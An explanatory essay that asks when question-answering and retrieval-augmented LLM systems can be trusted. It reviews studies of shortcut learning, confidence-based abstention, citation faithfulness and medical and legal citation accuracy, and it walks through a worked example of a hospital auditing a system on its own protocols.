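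A lower score on unfamiliar text is poor evidence of a shortcut by itself. The evidence is stronger when the model makes the errors that the shortcut would cause, such as answering the unanswerable questions that share many words with the passage. Small drops are evidence against the strongest claims about shortcuts. After fine-tuning only on Wikipedia passages, BERT-large scored 90.6 F1 on newspaper articles and 80.8 on product reviews, so its success on SQuAD cannot have depended mainly on quirks of the Wikipedia articles or of SQuAD's test set. The model may still be matching words, because that would work on the new passages too. The Wikipedia edits are only a weak test of word matching, since many of them did not change the sentence containing the answer.

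Contrast sets written for Reddit posts or reviews would separate these explanations better. Researchers could take questions that a model answers correctly on these texts, change a few words so that the answer changes, and run the same test on Wikipedia passages for comparison. A model that mainly lacks vocabulary should get fewer of the original questions right on the new texts but handle the edits about equally well on both. A model that matches words should keep giving its old answer on both.

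## When can such a system be trusted?

A test score estimates a question-answering system's accuracy on further questions from the same source as the test. A hospital that buys the system wants to know how often it will be right about the hospital's own documents, and the score applies to those only as far as they resemble the test data.

Suppose a model always answers by word matching, and this gives the wrong answer to 2% of the test questions. The model scores 98%. If the hospital's documents repeat similar sentences about different drugs, word matching might fail on 20% of questions there, and accuracy would fall to 80%. A model that reads properly but makes random mistakes on 2% of questions would probably do about as well on the hospital's documents as on the test. Both models score 98% on the test, so we can't tell them apart by that score.

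Ordinary test data contains few questions that a model using context would answer differently from one using shortcuts. For instance, words such as "almost" hardly ever changed the answer in the questions that Schlegel and colleagues checked. If shortcut and context lead to different answers on 1% of questions, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no such question.

Users will not easily notice the errors either. A model that matches words returns a name or date of the right type from the document, and an LLM puts it in a sentence as fluent as a correct answer. Someone has to read the document to find the mistake, even though the system was meant to make that reading unnecessary.

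### Letting the model abstain

One safeguard is to show an answer only when the model is confident. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD 1.1, then gave it 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets. BERT got 81% of the SQuAD questions right by exact match, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

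The system answers if its confidence c is at least a threshold γ, and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Raising γ usually makes the answers more accurate but lowers coverage, so the team compared methods by their coverage at a fixed accuracy.

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability BERT gives to its chosen span. This worked poorly on the mixture of SQuAD and other datasets because BERT's accuracy at a given confidence differed between them. At a confidence of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets. A threshold strict enough for the unfamiliar questions therefore rejects many correct answers to the familiar ones. When all the questions came from one source, raw confidence did about as well as the team's more elaborate method.

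That method adds a second model, the calibrator, which predicts whether BERT's answer is correct from the passage length, the answer length and BERT's five highest probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one additional dataset, then tested it with a different unfamiliar dataset. The results are averages over all 20 pairings.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
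|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Raw confidence, BERT also trained on the additional dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the additional dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect judge of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row is calculated from BERT's accuracy on the mixture, which was 59.9%. At 80% accuracy, a perfect judge would release all the correct answers and could add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of those released, for a coverage of 59.9/0.8 = 74.9%. At 90% accuracy, the best calibrator released less than half as many answers as a perfect judge would.

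The calibrator may itself use a shortcut. Without passage length as an input, the share of questions the system could answer at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%. Long passages contain more wrong candidate answers, but length also differs between datasets, so the calibrator could be detecting which dataset a question comes from rather than whether the answer is correct.

Some of the calibrator's apparent mistakes were reasonable. In one pairing, the team examined 100 HotpotQA questions on which the calibrator had wrongly expected BERT to fail. In 65 of them, the passage contained only one plausible answer, so BERT had probably guessed. Abstaining on those questions loses correct answers that BERT may have reached for the wrong reason.

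Low confidence did not reliably identify questions that the passage does not answer. When low confidence was used to pick out the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, the calibrator scored 54.0, compared with 48.9 for always abstaining. These questions closely resemble answerable ones, so we should not expect a model that matches words to be less confident about them.

More recent methods for LLMs offer statistical guarantees. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) measures the error rate at each threshold on a calibration set, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive threshold that meets a chosen limit. With high probability, the error rate among the released answers stays below that limit. Other methods limit the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, which is a weaker guarantee. If a system answers 20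 of 100 questions and gets five wrong, only 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer, but 25% of the released answers are wrong.

Such guarantees assume that the calibration questions resemble the ones the system will face, so a hospital has to calibrate on its own questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that its guarantee no longer holds when the two sets of questions differ, although its confidence estimates still beat the models' own token probabilities in tests where they do. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) moves a calibrator from TriviaQA to Natural Questions and also offers no guarantee there.

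### Asking for the evidence

A system can also show which part of the document supports its answer. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, numbered the lines of long texts and required 13 LLMs to cite every line their answer was based on. Their joint score counts a response as correct only if the answer is right and the model cited every required line.

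Some of the tests adapt NoLiMa, whose questions share almost no words with the relevant sentence. In one, the text says Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. In the two-needle version, a second sentence says that brandade is made with salted cod. The table shows how often some of the models cited each sentence.

| Model | Primary evidence (the diet) | Secondary evidence (the dish) |
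|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |

GPT-4o's citation rate for the second sentence may be low because the model had already learned in training that brandade contains fish, not because it missed the sentence. If so, leaving out the citation accurately reflected what it relied on, but the instructions required an answer based only on the text.

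To check whether models would use the text when it contradicted their own knowledge, the team replaced the second sentence with a false one, such as a claim that falafel contains minced lamb, and then asked who could not eat falafel. On average, correct answers fell from 76.2% to 69.2% and the joint score from 49.9% to 44.0%. Banerjee and colleagues describe the gap between the two scores as widening under contradiction, but on these averages it narrowed slightly, from 26.3 points to 25.2. For GLM-5.2, it narrowed from six points to two.

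Even a correct answer about falafel does not prove that the model used the false sentence. Stuart may be the only character whose diet the text mentions, so a model could pick him without using any information about what is in the dish.

The gap was wider on news articles. In a pilot with 50 questions, each requiring two to four facts from different articles, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly but had a joint score of 28%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% and 8%, and Gemini 3 Flash 78% and 28%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the joint score gives no credit for citing the same fact from an unlabelled line.

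A model can also be right without the evidence when a search program selects the passages it reads, a setup many companies use. When GPT-5 received only the top ten search results, it answered 60% of the pilot questions correctly, although the results contained all the labelled facts for just 28%. It therefore answered at least 32% of the questions correctly without all of those facts. It may have guessed, remembered the news or found the information in unlabelled lines.

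### What a citation proves

A model can give a correct answer with a correct citation without having relied on the cited text. Banerjee and colleagues warn against treating a citation as a guarantee of faithful reasoning. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited text supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on that text. They estimated that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

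Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control. The model answered each question from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence in the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

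The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on one drawn from the web. Without the four words, the prompt was identical to the original and the citation did not move, so the words caused the change. The control mattered more in another version of the test, which altered a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. There the model cited the passage in every case before the alteration and in 79% to 90% of cases after it, so the high rates don't show that the alteration attracted the citation.

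The result resembles word matching in reading comprehension, except that here the shared words attract the citation rather than the answer. A passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" does offer some support for the claim, so the result is less damning than it first appears. The test also does not show that the citations that did not move were faithful. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

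### Medical guidelines and legal research

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, examined how well LLMs support their medical answers. They gave 14 models 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with the relevant sections. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked that the quotation was genuine, and another LLM judged whether it supported the whole claim. The researchers also searched the same sections for better quotations where the models' own were inadequate.

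| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always quoted the guidelines accurately, but most of its claims included details missing from the quotation. The search found support for about half of all its claims elsewhere in the text it had read, so the low score mostly reflects incomplete quotations rather than invented medical details. Still, a doctor who checked only the quotation could not fully confirm most of the claims. The study measured whether readers could verify the answers, not whether the advice was right for a patient.

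In law, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested commercial tools on more than 200 research questions, and people reviewed the answers. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that several newer products matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the 200-question benchmark left out the market leaders. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the tools tested in 2024 have improved.

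Correct answers may also rest on the wrong law. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026), a Qwen model failed to cite the right provision in 23.3% of its correct answers to civil-law questions when it could recall the relevant statute in a separate test, and in 64.1% when it could not. Another model, Gemma, gave 371 correct answers without citing the right provision, and 241 of them cited a different one. In those 241 cases, a client would see a correct conclusion and a normal-looking citation.

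### An audit of 100 questions

A hospital could learn more by testing the system on its own documents. For example, it could randomly select 100 questions that staff asked about its treatment protocols last year, have pharmacists write the correct answers, and instruct the system to use only the protocol it is given.

The system gets 90 right. Allowing for chance, the hospital can claim an accuracy of roughly 83% to 94% on questions like these, but it needs other evidence to claim that the system bases its answers on the protocols.

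Next, the hospital removes the protocols and asks the 90 questions again. The system still gets 35 right, from general medical knowledge or by guessing. Those 35 answers don't show that it uses the protocols. A high number here is realistic in medicine, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that LLMs could answer many biomedical questions with no evidence. The other 55 answers depended on something in the protocols, though it could have been a single word.

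The pharmacists then edit test copies of all 90 protocols. For example, they change a dose of 5 mg to 7 mg wherever it occurs. The system gives the new answer to 72 questions: 50 of the 55 that needed the protocol and 22 of the 35 that did not. Those 22 show that a model can be able to answer without the document and still use the document when it has one, so the second step alone cannot establish that the system ignores the text. On 13 questions the system gives the old answer from memory, which would be dangerous wherever the hospital's protocol differs from common practice. The remaining five answers are wrong in other ways.

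For these 72 cases, the hospital may claim that the system's answer follows the stated fact. Word matching could also produce those answers, so the pharmacists add a similarly worded sentence about a different group of patients, such as one giving the dose for children. With that sentence added, the system gets 60 of the 72 right.

| Test | Result | What the hospital may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original protocols | 90 of 100 right | Accuracy of about 83–94% on questions like these |
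| No protocol | 35 of the 90 still right | At least 55 answers depended on the protocol |
| Edited fact | 72 of the 90 follow the edit | These answers follow what the protocol states |
| Similar sentence added | 60 of the 72 right | These answers also withstand one kind of misleading overlap |

The system is still about 90% accurate on ordinary questions, not 60%. The last test shows what could happen if many protocols contained such sentences. Even if all 72 answers had passed it, 72 questions would be too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 4%. The pharmacists should also have a colleague answer the edited questions, since a careless edit can make a good system look bad.

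If a system's answer changes to match an edited fact, the system is using its documents, but the documents may be wrong. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took real clinical trial reports and replaced the treatment with an invented word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The nine LLMs they tested mostly drew the same conclusions as they had from the genuine reports, even when the treatment was mustard gas or a SIM card. The models answered "uncertain" more often when given the question without the report, so some evidently had relevant knowledge that they didn't use. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. All of these answers would have passed the third test in the hospital's audit.

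### Do the reasons matter?

Some people would say it does not matter how a system reaches its answers if it is right often enough on the inputs it is meant for. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. A shortcut does harm only where it gives the wrong answer, and testing on a large enough random sample of real questions will show how often that happens. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator reduced errors without information about how BERT reached its answers. The Wikipedia edits described earlier barely lowered encoder models' scores, which also supports this view.

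The opposing view is that a test score is weak evidence of how a model will do on a new kind of document unless we know why it scored as it did. Among Liao and Liang's small transformers, models that differed only in their random seed did almost equally well on the usual test but relied on a shortcut to very different degrees. More testing of the same kind would not have shown which model to trust. An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. Wu and colleagues found that some Wikipedia edits turned wrong answers into right ones, which partly offset the errors that other edits caused.

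The comparison with drugs holds only while the patients resemble those in the trial. For a question-answering system, this means the share q of questions on which the shortcut fails must stay about the same. A company that extracts the due date from one standard invoice can measure q and check it again when the form changes, so it has little need to know how the model finds the date. A hospital whose staff can ask anything about any document cannot measure q directly, because it cannot draw a random sample of next year's questions.

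Knowing why the system gives its answers would help the hospital decide which changes to test. If it answers by matching words, a new protocol with separate doses for adults and children is a risk, while a new typeface or an extra chapter on parking is not. But nobody can yet reliably work this out from a model's internals, its citations or its written reasoning. The hospital can only use edited documents to rule out particular shortcuts, and it would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model.
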